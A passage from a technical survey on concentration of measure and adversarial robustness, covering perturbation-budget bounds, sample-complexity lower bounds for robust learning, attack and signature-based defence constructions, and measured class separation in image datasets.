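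The argument fails when the error is exponentially small in n. If ε = exp(−cn) for a fixed c > 0, the first term tends to √(c/k2) instead of zero. With c = 1, the Gaussian budget for a risk of one half is already about as large as the typical distance. A classifier with positive error can therefore escape the bound, but only if its error is exponentially small. Diochnos and colleagues use this requirement to derive lower bounds on the number of training examples.

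The adversary's task is much easier when the error shrinks only polynomially. At ε = 1/n, the first term is about √(ln n/(k2·n)), so the budget grows only by a factor of order √(ln n). The introduction to the full paper omits this factor when it describes perturbations of order √n under the unnormalized distance, but the conference version allows for it.

### The formula for exponential decay

The theorem accepts any upper bound on α, so it also covers spaces where concentration is weaker than Gaussian. If α(b) ≤ k1·exp(−λb), solving the same two conditions gives a budget of

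[ln(k1/ε) + ln(k1/γ)] / λ.

There are no square roots here, so the two terms combine into the single logarithm ln(k1²/(εγ)). The bound on the average distance becomes

[(1 − ε)·ln(k1/ε) + k1 − (1 − ρ)] / λ.

The distribution on the line with density exp(−|x|)/2 has α(b) = exp(−b)/2, so k1 = 1/2 and λ = 1. For ε = γ = 0.01, the formula gives a budget of 2·ln 50 ≈ 7.82. If the error region is the top 1% of the line, this is exactly the distance from its edge to the bottom 1%, so the formula is tight. But two random inputs are 1.5 apart on average, so the budget is large and the bound does not show that small perturbations can reach the error region.

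In high dimensions, λ is typically of order √n when distance is Euclidean distance divided by √n. The budget at a fixed error then still falls like 1/√n, as in a normal Lévy family. But reducing the error helps the defender more under exponential decay. With k1 = 1/2, going from an error of 1% to one in a million multiplies the budget by 2.2, compared with 1.4 under Gaussian-type decay. For the budget to tend to zero under exponential decay, the error must be at least exp(−o(√n)) instead of exp(−o(n)), which just excludes the example of an error of exp(−√n).

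### Comparison with exact isoperimetry

When the slowest-expanding sets are known, k1 and k2 are not needed. The exact budget for the Gaussian is [Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) + Φ⁻¹(1 − γ)]/√n. For random bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that the number of flips approaches half the bracketed sum times √n as n grows. Raising the risk from 1% to 99% takes about 2.33√n flips, compared with 3.03√n from the general formula. For 10,000 bits, that is about 233 flips instead of 303.

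The advantage of the exact result depends on how small the errors are:

| ε = γ | Exact Gaussian budget, times √n | Formula with k1 = k2 = 1/2, times √n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.56 | 3.59 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 4.65 | 5.59 | 1.20 |
| One in a million | 9.51 | 10.25 | 1.08 |

The ratio tends to 1 because Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is close to √(2·ln(1/ε)) when ε is tiny. The exact result therefore matters most for ordinary error rates, which are the ones people usually care about. The ratio also tends to 1 only with the right value of k2. With the constants from Herbst's argument, it never falls below 2, however small ε is.

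Transport inequalities come between these two cases. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) uses Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality and a lemma of Marton's to show that, on a rich set of distributions, no classifier is robust even to perturbations comparable to the natural noise in the problem. Marton's argument works for a set of any size. If the transport inequality holds with constant C, carrying probability from the error region to the inputs that remain out of reach gives a budget of

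√(2C·ln(1/ε)) + √(2C·ln(1/γ)).

For the Gaussian, C = 1/n, and the budget at 1% is 6.07/√n, which is 30% above the exact value. But the argument doesn't require knowing which sets expand least, and it gives the correct k2 without the loss in Herbst's method.

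## What the theorem implies for learning: sample size and computation

In a normal Lévy family with typical distances of about 1, a classifier can withstand perturbations of size up to b only if its ordinary error is exponentially small in b²n. A learner trained on m random examples has probably seen none from some set of probability well below 1/m, and it may be wrong there. Robustness therefore requires exponentially many examples, unless the problem lets the learner go directly from a small error to zero error.

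Diochnos and colleagues made this argument precise in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner receives m independent inputs from μ with their true labels. The true labelling, called the concept, can be any member of a set called the concept class. For every concept in the class, the learner must have at least a given probability of outputting a classifier whose risk is below a target. Here the risk is the adversarial risk instead of the ordinary error used in standard PAC learning.

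### Concepts that differ on a tiny set

A concept class is q-close if it contains two concepts that disagree on a set of probability exactly q. The theorem requires the class to be q-close, up to a constant factor, for every q from 1 down to a value exponentially small in n. Half-spaces through the centre of a Gaussian qualify, because two half-spaces whose boundaries meet at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of the inputs. Monotone conjunctions on random bits, where the true label is "yes" if every bit on some list is 1, also qualify, because adding one bit to a list of k − 1 bits changes the label with probability 2⁻ᵏ.

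For such a class on a normal Lévy family, any learner robust to a budget b needs at least 2^(C·b²n) examples, for some constant C > 0. This holds even if the learner only has to keep the adversarial risk below 90% and is allowed to fail 49% of the time.

1. Choose two concepts that disagree on a set D of probability about 1/(100m). With probability at least 99%, none of the m examples falls in D, and the data then look the same under both concepts.
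2. On each input in D, the learner's classifier is wrong under at least one of the two concepts. Under one of them its total error is therefore at least μ(D)/2, or about 1/(200m). If a coin toss decides which concept is true, the learner ends up with at least this error more than 49% of the time, so the same holds for one fixed choice.
3. By the two expansions, an error of 1/(200m) gives an adversarial risk of 99% at a budget of order √(ln m)/√n. To withstand a budget b, the learner needs ln m to be at least of order b²n.

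The result also covers randomized classifiers, with 49% in place of 90%. For half-spaces under a Gaussian distribution, it applies to at least half of all concepts. If the adversary may also delete a tiny share of the training examples, no sample size is enough.

The bound does not apply to classes without close pairs, such as parities. Any two different parities of n bits disagree on exactly half of all n-bit strings, so a uniformly random example rules out a given wrong parity with probability 1/2. There are 2ⁿ parities, so n + 10 examples are enough to identify the right one with probability above 99.9%. A learner that has identified it has no error region, so its adversarial risk is zero at every budget.

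### Hardness at much smaller budgets

Conjunctions are much harder to learn robustly than concentration alone implies. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved a lower bound on sample size that is exponential in the number of flips b itself. Their proof uses two conjunctions of 2b bits each, with no bits in common. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability 4⁻ᵇ, so with fewer than about 0.35·4ᵇ examples, there is at least an even chance that both conjunctions label every example "no".

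Yet the adversarial risk of one conjunction measured against the other is at least about 1/2. A random string has at least b ones on the second list with probability above one half, and b flips then make the second conjunction true and leave the first one false. A kind of triangle inequality then bounds the learner's risk. If two concepts disagree at some point near x, any classifier is wrong at that point under one of them, so its adversarial risks under the two concepts add up to at least the risk between them. Any classifier the learner outputs therefore has an adversarial risk of at least about 1/4 under one of the two conjunctions.

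The table compares the two lower bounds for conjunctions on 10,000 random bits. The concentration column uses the exact isoperimetric inequality for the cube and a risk target of 90%. The other column is for a stricter target of risk below about 1/4.

| Flips | Share of typical distance | Examples needed, from concentration | Examples needed, from Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | No useful bound | 360,000 |
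| 20 | 0.4% | No useful bound | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 250 | 5% | 25 | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 500 | 10% | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰⁰ |

Without an adversary, the number of examples needed to learn conjunctions is only proportional to n. The concentration bound has the form 2^(C·b²/n), where b is the number of flips allowed to the adversary, so it is trivial until b reaches about √n and then grows very fast. Its advantage is that it applies to any concentrated space with close pairs of concepts.

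At b = log₂ n, the quantity 4ᵇ equals n², which is still polynomial. Robust learning stops being feasible at roughly this value of b. Gourdeau and colleagues show that polynomially many examples are enough against log n flips for k-decision lists, which are sequences of if–then rules that each test at most k bits. Their result holds for any distribution in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. The proof shows that if a k-decision list's error region has polynomially small probability, the region stays small when expanded by log n flips. On uniform bits, though, the polynomial's degree in n grows like k·8ᵏ·4^(k²), which is 32,768 for k = 2, before a constant factor.

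Robust learning requires some assumption about the distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues (2019) consider strings whose first two bits are always equal. No amount of data can determine whether the true label is the first bit or the second, and the choice doesn't affect ordinary error. But flipping one of these bits makes them differ, so any classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2 under one of the two labellings. The paper extends this argument to every concept class except trivial ones with at most two functions. The argument doesn't rely on concentration, because the classifier's ordinary error can be zero.

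*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies two kinds of query that a learner could use alongside its training examples. The first requests the true label of an input near a training example. With these queries, robustly learning conjunctions on uniform bits still takes a total number of examples and queries exponential in b. The second uses a stronger oracle, which compares a candidate classifier with the truth throughout a ball around a training example and returns a disagreement if there is one. If the ball's radius equals the adversary's budget, robust learning becomes possible for some classes with no assumption about the distribution. With any smaller radius, such learning is impossible for many classes, regardless of sample size. An attack program that finds misclassified inputs could stand in for this oracle, so adversarial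 training is an imperfect version of learning with it.

### Why the corrupted-input definition needs fewer examples

Under the corrupted-input definition, robust learning needs at most polynomially more data than ordinary learning in many settings. A general bound by Omar Montasser and colleagues depends on the VC dimension of a class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and on its dual VC dimension, which is the same quantity with inputs and concepts exchanged. Gourdeau and colleagues quote the bound as a number of examples that grows like the VC dimension times the square of the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension can be exponential in the VC dimension, but for half-spaces both are about n.

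These results are compatible with the exponential lower bound because the two use different definitions of risk. For example, suppose the true labelling is a half-space through the centre of a standard Gaussian, and the adversary can move inputs by up to r = 0.1. About 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, and the adversary can push them across it, so even the true labelling has a risk of about 8% under the corrupted-input definition. The theorems guarantee a classifier almost as good as the best one available, which doesn't require the learner to avoid errors on these inputs.

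Under the error-region definition, the true labelling has zero risk, so any risk comes from the learner's errors. Suppose the boundaries of two half-spaces meet at a tiny angle. From almost any input within r of one boundary, the adversary can move to a point just beside that boundary that the two half-spaces label differently. If one half-space is the true labelling and the learner outputs the other, the risk is therefore about 8%, however small the angle is. No fixed number of examples can distinguish all such pairs, so by the triangle inequality every learner has a risk of at least about 4% on some half-space. At r = 1 this lower bound rises to 34%. Diochnos and colleagues remark that robust learning of half-spaces can be ruled out altogether with exact real numbers. On a computer, finite precision leaves finitely many half-spaces, and exponentially many examples may be enough to identify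 the right one.

At larger budgets, the corrupted-input standard becomes very easy to meet. If r = 10, the adversary can push almost every input across the true boundary, so the true half-space has a risk of nearly 1. A classifier that always answers "yes" has a risk of 1/2, and no classifier does much better. A learner can match that risk with hardly any data, but the resulting classifier is useless.

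A learner can in principle compute the corrupted-input risk on the training sample and minimize it, because this risk requires no labels beyond those in the sample. The learner cannot do the same for the error-region risk.

### What an efficient learner can do

Besides having enough samples, a learner has to find a robust classifier in reasonable time. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) starts from a standard method that fits a polynomial to the labels and predicts from its sign. The resulting classifier's accuracy is competitive with that of the best half-space, but it may not be robust. For example, the sign of a product of many coordinates changes within a very short distance of most inputs. Lange and Vasilyan therefore constrain the fit so that random noise rarely changes the prediction, and then smooth away isolated labels.

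*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) extends this to every class in which each classifier has at most a fraction Kr of Gaussian inputs within r of its decision boundary, for all r. The paper's algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within η of the best in the class, with at most a constant times Kr of the inputs within r of its own boundary. Computing how much a polynomial can vary within a ball is NP-hard in general. The algorithm avoids this computation by adding to the polynomial a variable for the distance the adversary may move, and constraining the slopes so that the polynomial itself gives bounds on its range.

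For small r, the running time in d dimensions is about d^(K²/η²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial for fixed K and η, but the exponent is about 100 when K = 1 and η = 10%. The guarantee is meaningful only for r below 1/K, which is at most one standard deviation, while a typical input has length √d. Concentration does not rule out robust predictions when r is this small, but if a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the inputs, an adversary with r = 2.33 can change the prediction on at least 98% of them.

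In other problems, a robust classifier exists and a modest sample determines it, but no efficient learner can find it. Gourdeau and colleagues construct such problems by taking any problem that is hard to learn, repeating every input bit many times, and appending the true label as one last bit. An ordinary learner only has to read the last bit. The adversary can flip that bit, so a robust learner can't rely on it and would have to solve the original problem. The construction works under both the error-region and the corrupted-input definitions.

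### Finding the nearby error

For inputs with independent coordinates under Hamming distance, an adversary can find the nearby error in polynomial time. The attack in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) changes on the order of √n coordinates when the ordinary error is a constant. It needs only query access to the classifier and the true labelling, and the ability to draw random inputs. But it works with so few changes only when the error is fairly large, and below an error of about 1/√n its guarantee is trivial.

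Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this limit. Their algorithm uses a budget of order √(n·ln(1/(εγ))) to move all but a fraction γ of inputs into the error region. This budget matches the one in the existence theorem up to a constant factor, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/γ.

The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the chance that the finished input will be misclassified if the remaining coordinates are random. It changes the current coordinate only if the best available value would multiply this chance by at least e^λ or the existing value would divide it by at least that much. The 2018 attack used sums instead of ratios, so when the initial chance was tiny, one unlucky coordinate could reduce it to zero before the attack reacted.

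The number of changes follows from tracking the logarithm of the chance, which starts at ln ε and must end at 0. Each change is worth at least λ, and each unchanged coordinate loses at most λ²/2 on average. If the estimates were exact, the expected number of changes would therefore satisfy

λ·E[changes] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best choice of λ gives at most √(2n·ln(1/ε)) changes on average. For 10,000 coordinates and an error of 1%, that is about 303 changes, twice the bound of about 152 that McDiarmid's inequality gives for the average distance to an error. The chance can become too small to estimate by sampling, so the algorithm stops if it falls below a threshold, which rarely happens.

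The running time grows with 1/ε, so the search is not efficient for exponentially small errors, even though the existence theorem covers them. The attack also requires true labels to test whether an input is misclassified. The same procedure works for poisoning training sets.

Simpler searches can fail. Suppose the error region consists of all strings with fewer 1s than average. A typical string outside it has an excess of 1s of order √n, and changing about that many 1s to 0s moves it into the region. But flipping √n random bits changes the number of 1s by only about n^(1/4), so sampling nearby strings almost never succeeds. Etesami and colleagues prove that any method needs exponentially many queries if it fixes them in advance or queries only strings within the budget. Their own algorithm avoids this by querying complete random strings far from the original. They also extend the result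 to Gaussian inputs under ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, by representing each Gaussian coordinate as a count of random bits.

### Hardness that protects a classifier

When an input's coordinates are not independent, a nearby error can be computationally infeasible to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The construction starts with any classifier that is vulnerable under Hamming distance and attaches to each input a new public key and a signature of the input under that key. The new classifier checks the signature, answers as before if it is valid, and abstains if it isn't.

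An adversary who alters the original part of the input needs a new valid signature, which no efficient algorithm can forge. Replacing the public key with the adversary's own would also work, but an error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that this takes more changes than the adversary is allowed. An adversary with unlimited computation can find a valid signature by trying them all, and inserting it takes few changes because signatures are short. The classifier is therefore robust to efficient adversaries but not to unbounded ones. The search algorithms for product spaces don't apply here because the signature depends on the rest of the input.

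The construction counts abstention as a success for the defender and uses the corrupted-input definition. Garg and colleagues also give a version in which the classifier always answers. Inputs labelled 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs labelled 0 carry copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if it finds a valid signature. An efficient adversary cannot forge a signature or spoil every valid copy within its budget, but a computationally unbounded one can write a valid signature into any input labelled 0, which raises the risk from zero to 1/2.

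Protection of this kind always depends on hard computational problems. Suppose efficient adversaries succeed noticeably less often than unbounded ones against some learner, and the inputs are easy to generate. One can then train a classifier, draw an input, and write the statement "there is a successful attack within the budget" as a logical formula. The formula is true whenever an attack exists, but efficient algorithms often fail to find one. By combining many such formulas, Garg and colleagues obtain puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve more than a negligible share of the time. If every problem in NP were easy on average, no such gap between adversaries could exist. They leave open whether a gap exists for a natural task such as image classification.

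## When the true classes are far apart

The two-step theorem puts no condition on the true labelling c. But concentration limits how stable any labelling of the input space can be, including c.

### A different label near almost every input

Mahloujifar and colleagues make this precise with the prediction-change theorem in their appendix. It applies to any function f that assigns labels to inputs, provided no label covers more than a share 1 − s of them, where 0 < s ≤ 1/2. If α(b₁) < s/2 and α(b₂) ≤ γ/2, then all but a share γ of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an input that f labels differently.

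The proof sorts the labels into two groups. Mahloujifar and colleagues assert that one group can hold more than s/2 and at most 1/2 of the probability, but they don't show why. A short argument gives slightly more:

- If one label covers more than half the inputs, it forms one group. The other labels together hold at least s.
- If no label covers more than half but one covers at least 1/3, that label forms a group by itself.
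- If every label covers less than 1/3, add labels one at a time until their total reaches 1/3. The last label adds less than 1/3, so the total stays below 2/3, and each group holds at least 1/3.

The smaller group A therefore holds at least s or 1/3 of the inputs, whichever is less, and the larger group B holds at least 1/2. Since μ(A) > α(b₁), the two expansions bring all but γ/2 of the inputs within b₁ + b₂ of A. One expansion is enough for B, so all but γ/2 of the inputs lie within b₂ of it. At least 1 − γ of the inputs are therefore within b₁ + b₂ of both groups. Each of these inputs is in one group, and the other group contains a nearby input with a different label.

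If the labels can be split into two equally frequent groups, A does not need its first expansion either. With ten equally frequent labels on strings of 10,000 random bits, 99% of the strings can be given a different label by flipping at most about 129 bits in each, however the labels are arranged.

The same appendix has a version for a single label. If the label's share of the inputs exceeds α(b₁), and α(b₂) ≤ γ, then all but a share γ of inputs lie within b₁ + b₂ of an input with that label. The proof uses the same two-step argument, with the label's region in place of the error region. In a normal Lévy family, the necessary budget tends to zero for every label whose share is not exponentially small.

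These proofs don't require f to be a trained classifier, so we can take f = c. On a concentrated space, almost every input is then close to a true member of every other class that is not extremely rare. If photographs were concentrated at the scale of imperceptible changes, almost every photograph of a cat could be changed imperceptibly into a genuine photograph of a dog, or into one of a ship.

### Stable labels and concentration exclude each other

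Suppose there are ten equally frequent classes, and any two inputs from different classes are at least D apart. Any five classes together have probability 1/2, and expanding them by a budget b below D reaches none of the other five. So α(b) = 1/2, as with two distant clusters. α can't be larger, because every set lies inside its own expansion.

The two-step theorem requires α(b₁) < ε, so at budgets below D it applies only to classifiers that are wrong more than half the time.

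With unequal classes, the grouping argument shows that α(b) is at least the smaller of s and 1/3. For example, if one class holds 95% of the inputs, the theorem gives no bound at these budgets for a classifier with an error of 5% or less.

A few ambiguous inputs, meaning inputs within b of another class, make little difference. If they make up a share η of all inputs, one of the two halves contains at most half of them. Expanding the other half by b then adds at most η/2, so α(b) is at least (1 − η)/2. If 2% of photographs are ambiguous, α(b) is still at least 49%.

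The error-region and corrupted-input definitions agree when no move within the budget changes the true label, and Mahloujifar and colleagues write that they coincide in natural settings such as image classification. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* calls this condition the proximity assumption and treats it as approximately true for small perturbations. But by the appendix theorem, the condition cannot hold at a budget for which the space of images is concentrated. The two-step theorem gives no useful bound if the labels are stable, and if they are not, the nearby error may be an image that a person would also label differently from the original, which is not what most people mean by an adversarial example.

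Concentration may still set in at budgets above D. An attack of that size is large enough to carry some inputs into another class.

### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs in nine broad classes). For every training image and every test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, in ℓ∞ with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the results of a control in which they assigned the labels at random.

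| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Training images | Test to training | Training images, random labels | Test to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The figures for the original labels exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images, such as a house number that appears twice with different labels. Without those images, every distance is more than twice the usual attack budget.

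Yang and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. They prove that such a distribution has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. If an input moves by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays correct. Their result does not contradict the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, because the classifier has no ordinary error.

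However, the theorem requires the distance between all possible members of two classes, and the measurements cover only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that any images where the two classes come close are too rare to appear in the test set.

That argument is weak in high dimensions, where random samples are far apart even if the classes touch. Consider uniformly random points in a cube with 3,072 coordinates, labelled by whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. About 6% of points lie within ℓ∞ distance 0.031 of the other class. Yet among 50,000 random points, the closest two with different labels are typically about 0.92 apart, because two random points almost always differ greatly in at least one coordinate. By the measure in the table, these classes would look better separated than the MNIST digits.

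On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest distances between differently labelled images stay above twice the attack budget even when the labels are random, which points to the same problem. With the original labels, the smallest training distance is 3.2 times as large on MNIST and 1.7 times as large on CIFAR-10, so the closest pairs tend to share a class. But the average distance to a differently labelled training image hardly changes, from 0.476 to 0.479 on CIFAR-10.

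For MNIST there is also direct evidence that 0.737 is too high. Tramèr and colleagues turned digits into other digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.4. If the results count as digits that someone could have written, the classes are at most 0.4 apart.

The case for stable labels at small budgets therefore rests mostly on human judgement. A change of 0.031 per pixel, about 8 of the 255 brightness levels, seldom makes people see a dog instead of a cat. The sample distances are consistent with this but add little evidence.

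### Existence is easier than learning

Yang and colleagues also trained networks with the test images included in the training data. Under attack at the usual budgets, these networks labelled 99.98% of test images correctly on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Standard networks can therefore represent a function that is robust around nearly all the images in a dataset, but this experiment did not test robustness on new images.

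Results on CIFAR-10 were much worse for methods without access to the test images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, reached about 93% accuracy under attack on training images but only 44% on test images. The best combination of methods tested, which included dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), reached 52% on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

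### Concentration within each class

The theorem in Elvis Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* avoids the conflict with stable labels by assuming that each class's input distribution is concentrated. The classes may be any distance apart, because the theorem treats each one separately. Let μ_k be the distribution of inputs whose true label is k, and let ε_k be the share of those inputs that a classifier mislabels.

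The assumption is Talagrand's transport inequality. For some number σ_k, every distribution ν must satisfy

W₂(ν, μ_k) ≤ σ_k·√(2·D(ν‖μ_k)).

Here D is relative entropy, and W₂ is the earlier transport distance W with the root-mean-square distance in place of the average. The average is never larger than the root mean square, so Dohmatob's assumption is stronger than the earlier inequality. Its advantage is that, for Euclidean distance, if independent coordinates each satisfy it with the same σ_k, then any number of them together also satisfy it with that σ_k.

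The bound on accuracy comes from an expansion lemma, which Dohmatob proves by Marton's argument. Let B be the inputs that the classifier does not label k, which have probability ε_k under μ_k. Let R be the inputs farther than b from B, and let γ_k be their probability. Carrying probability from B to R, by way of μ_k, gives

b ≤ σ_k·√(2·ln(1/ε_k)) + σ_k·√(2·ln(1/γ_k)).

Write b_k for the first term on the right. For b ≥ b_k, solving for γ_k gives

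γ_k ≤ exp(−(b − b_k)²/(2σ_k²)).

R is the set of inputs the classifier still gets right after any attack within the budget, so γ_k is its robust accuracy on class k. At b = 2b_k, the upper bound on γ_k is ε_k. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of a class has a robust accuracy of at most 1% on that class when the budget is 6.07σ_k.

The theorem measures distance along the surface on which the class lies, so the altered input stays on that surface. If the classes do not overlap, the altered input is still a natural member of class k, and all three definitions of a successful attack agree for inputs that the classifier originally labels correctly. An adversary who can also leave the surface does at least as well, because a straight line is never longer than a path along the surface.

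The theorem also bounds the average distance from a member of class k to B by b_k + σ_k·√(π/2). The paper's introduction gives this formula correctly, but the theorem's statement omits the factor of 2 under the square root in b_k. For a Gaussian class with σ_k = 1 whose error set is a half-space of probability one in a billion, the average distance is 6.00, which exceeds the misprinted bound of 5.81.

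The overall risk an attacker can guarantee depends on how the errors are distributed among the classes. Suppose there are ten equally frequent classes with the same σ, and the overall error is 1%. If the errors are spread evenly, a budget of 6.07σ raises the overall risk to at least 99%. If they all fall in one class, the lower bound on overall risk never exceeds 10%, because the other nine classes may be perfectly robust.

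### Which classes the theorem covers

The main examples are distributions with density exp(−v) on a flat or curved space, where the Hessian of v plus the Ricci curvature of the space is at least 1/σ_k² in every direction. These include Gaussian classes whose variance is at most σ_k² in every direction, and the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius r in p + 1 dimensions, with σ_k = r/√(p − 1). For two concentric spheres, the theorem recovers the result of Gilmer and colleagues up to constants.

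An L-Lipschitz map multiplies σ_k by at most L, so the theorem extends to images that a smooth generative model produces from Gaussian noise. Adding a bounded function to v also preserves the inequality, but the paper's factor for σ_k grows exponentially with that function's range and is already 20 when the range is 3.

The abstract of *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* lists log-concave densities as sufficient, which is too broad. The exponential distribution is log-concave but lacks the Gaussian-type decay that the transport inequality requires. The curvature condition in the body of the paper excludes this distribution.

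The assumption is demanding because it requires the variance in every direction to be at most σ_k². Two random members of a class are typically √(2V) apart, where V is the variance summed over all directions. If one direction carries a share w of V, then 6.07σ_k is at least 4.29·√w times the typical distance. With 3,072 equally variable and independent directions, the budget can be as low as 7.7% of the typical distance. But if a single direction, such as overall brightness, carries 5% of the variance, the budget is at least 96% of the typical distance, and the theorem gives no information about small perturbations.

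### The missing factor of √p

For an adversary who may change each of p features by a limited amount, the paper states a much stronger corollary, in which the ℓ∞ budget is the Euclidean budget divided by √p. The corollary does not follow from the proof, which uses the fact that a vector's Euclidean length is at most √p times its largest coordinate. This implies that every ℓ∞ attack of size b is a Euclidean attack of size at most √p·b. The corollary requires the converse, which is false because a Euclidean attack of size √p·b may change a single coordinate by √p·b.

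The counterexample is the half-space of Prescott and colleagues, which depends on a single coordinate. Suppose a class is a standard Gaussian with 10,000 features, and the classifier is wrong on the 1% of inputs with the largest first feature. According to the corollary, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.061 reduces the robust accuracy to at most 1%, but it actually raises the risk from 1% to 1.2%.

The ℓ∞ statement is correct without the factor of √p, because a Euclidean attack of size b changes no feature by more than b. The corollary is also correct for ℓ1 distance, where the budget is √p times the Euclidean budget.

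### Stable features inside a class

The argument from stable true labels can also be turned on a single class. Suppose that 40% of dog photographs clearly show a dog facing left and 40% a dog facing right, and that the two groups are at least D apart. Carrying probability from one group to the other covers at least D, so Marton's argument gives

D ≤ 2σ_k·√(2·ln 2.5) = 2.71σ_k.

Therefore σ_k is at least 0.37D. For a classifier with a 1% error on dogs, the theorem's budget of 6.07σ_k is then at least 2.2D, more than twice the distance between the two groups. So the theorem cannot establish near-certain failure under changes too small to turn a dog around.

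The same holds for any visible feature that divides a class, such as breed, background or indoor lighting. Even two groups that each contain only 1% of the class must lie within 6.07σ_k of each other. The theorem can therefore apply at an imperceptible budget only if no such feature is stable under imperceptible changes. That is hard to believe for photographs, but more plausible for classes that consist of one pattern plus noise.

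### Dohmatob's experiments

Dohmatob tested the ℓ∞ corollary on simulated data and on MNIST. In the simulation, every feature was Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of η in one class and −η in the other. The robust accuracy of a small neural network fell slowly as the budget grew, then steeply once the budget passed the corollary's critical value. But an accurate classifier for this problem has to combine many features, and small changes to all of them add up. The experiment therefore does not test the claim that every classifier is this vulnerable.

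The simulation follows a problem by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, who proved that any classifier with an error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3 against changes of 2η per feature. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound holds only if the attack can change each feature by at least 2η, the distance between the two means. An attack of that size can move a typical member of one class to where the other class is most common.

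On MNIST, the accuracy of a convolutional network followed the same pattern, declining slowly from 98% and then falling steeply to chance. Dohmatob suggests that the digits may be concentrated too, but says that confirming this would take more extensive experiments.

Yang and colleagues' results count against this reading, at least for a budget of 0.1 per pixel. They trained the same network ordinarily and adversarially, and its accuracy on unperturbed test digits was 99.2% and 99.3% respectively. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 47% with ordinary training and 97% with adversarial training. If concentration had caused the ordinarily trained network's failures, the adversarially trained one should have failed about as often, because its error on unperturbed digits was almost as large.

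### Classes with bounded density

Shafahi and colleagues make a different assumption about each class, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* sets out. The inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, and the density of class i never exceeds U_i. If the classifier assigns label i to less than half the cube's volume, a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance b of a different prediction, with probability at least

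1 − U_i·exp(−πb²)/(2πb).

The classifier assigns other labels to more than half the cube's volume, so the volume farther than b from that region is at most exp(−πb²)/(2πb). The probability that a point from the class lies that far away is at most U_i times that volume. Since this bound uses the classifier's predictions and not its errors, it applies even to a perfect classifier.

If U_i = 1, a budget of 1 gives a probability of 99.3% in any dimension. But if the class fills only half the range of each coordinate, then U_i = 2ⁿ, and the bound becomes informative only at a budget of about 0.47·√n. That budget exceeds the typical distance between two random points of the cube, which is 0.41·√n.

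If two classes are a distance D apart, at least one of them has a maximum density of 2·exp(πD²/4) or more. This is because a class with maximum density U_i must fill a volume of at least 1/U_i, and by the two-step argument, two sets of that size in the cube cannot be very far apart. When D is a fixed fraction of the typical distance, this bound grows exponentially with n.

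## Measuring concentration in image datasets

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so we have to estimate the general expansion function h(ε, b) from a sample of images. This means finding a region that holds at least a share ε of the images and, when expanded by b, contains as few images as possible.

### Estimating h from a sample

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the distribution μ is unknown and that no program can try every subset of the space. They therefore estimate the probability of a set by the share of sample images in it, and search only a collection of simple sets, such as unions of a few balls.

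Using simple sets also helps prevent the search from overfitting to the sample. If the search could use any set, it could choose one containing 5% of the sample images and nothing around them. Images in a high-dimensional sample are usually far apart, so expanding this set by a small budget would reach no other sample image. The estimate would then be 5%, even for a highly concentrated distribution.

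Suppose the sample share of every set in the collection, and of every expanded set, is within δ of its true probability. Let h_G(ε, b) be the smallest probability that the b-expansion of a set in the collection can have when the set itself has probability at least ε. Then the estimate lies between h_G(ε − δ, b) − δ and h_G(ε + δ, b) + δ.

- For the lower limit, take the set that expands least on the sample. Its true probability is at least ε − δ, and the true probability of its expansion is at most δ above the estimate.
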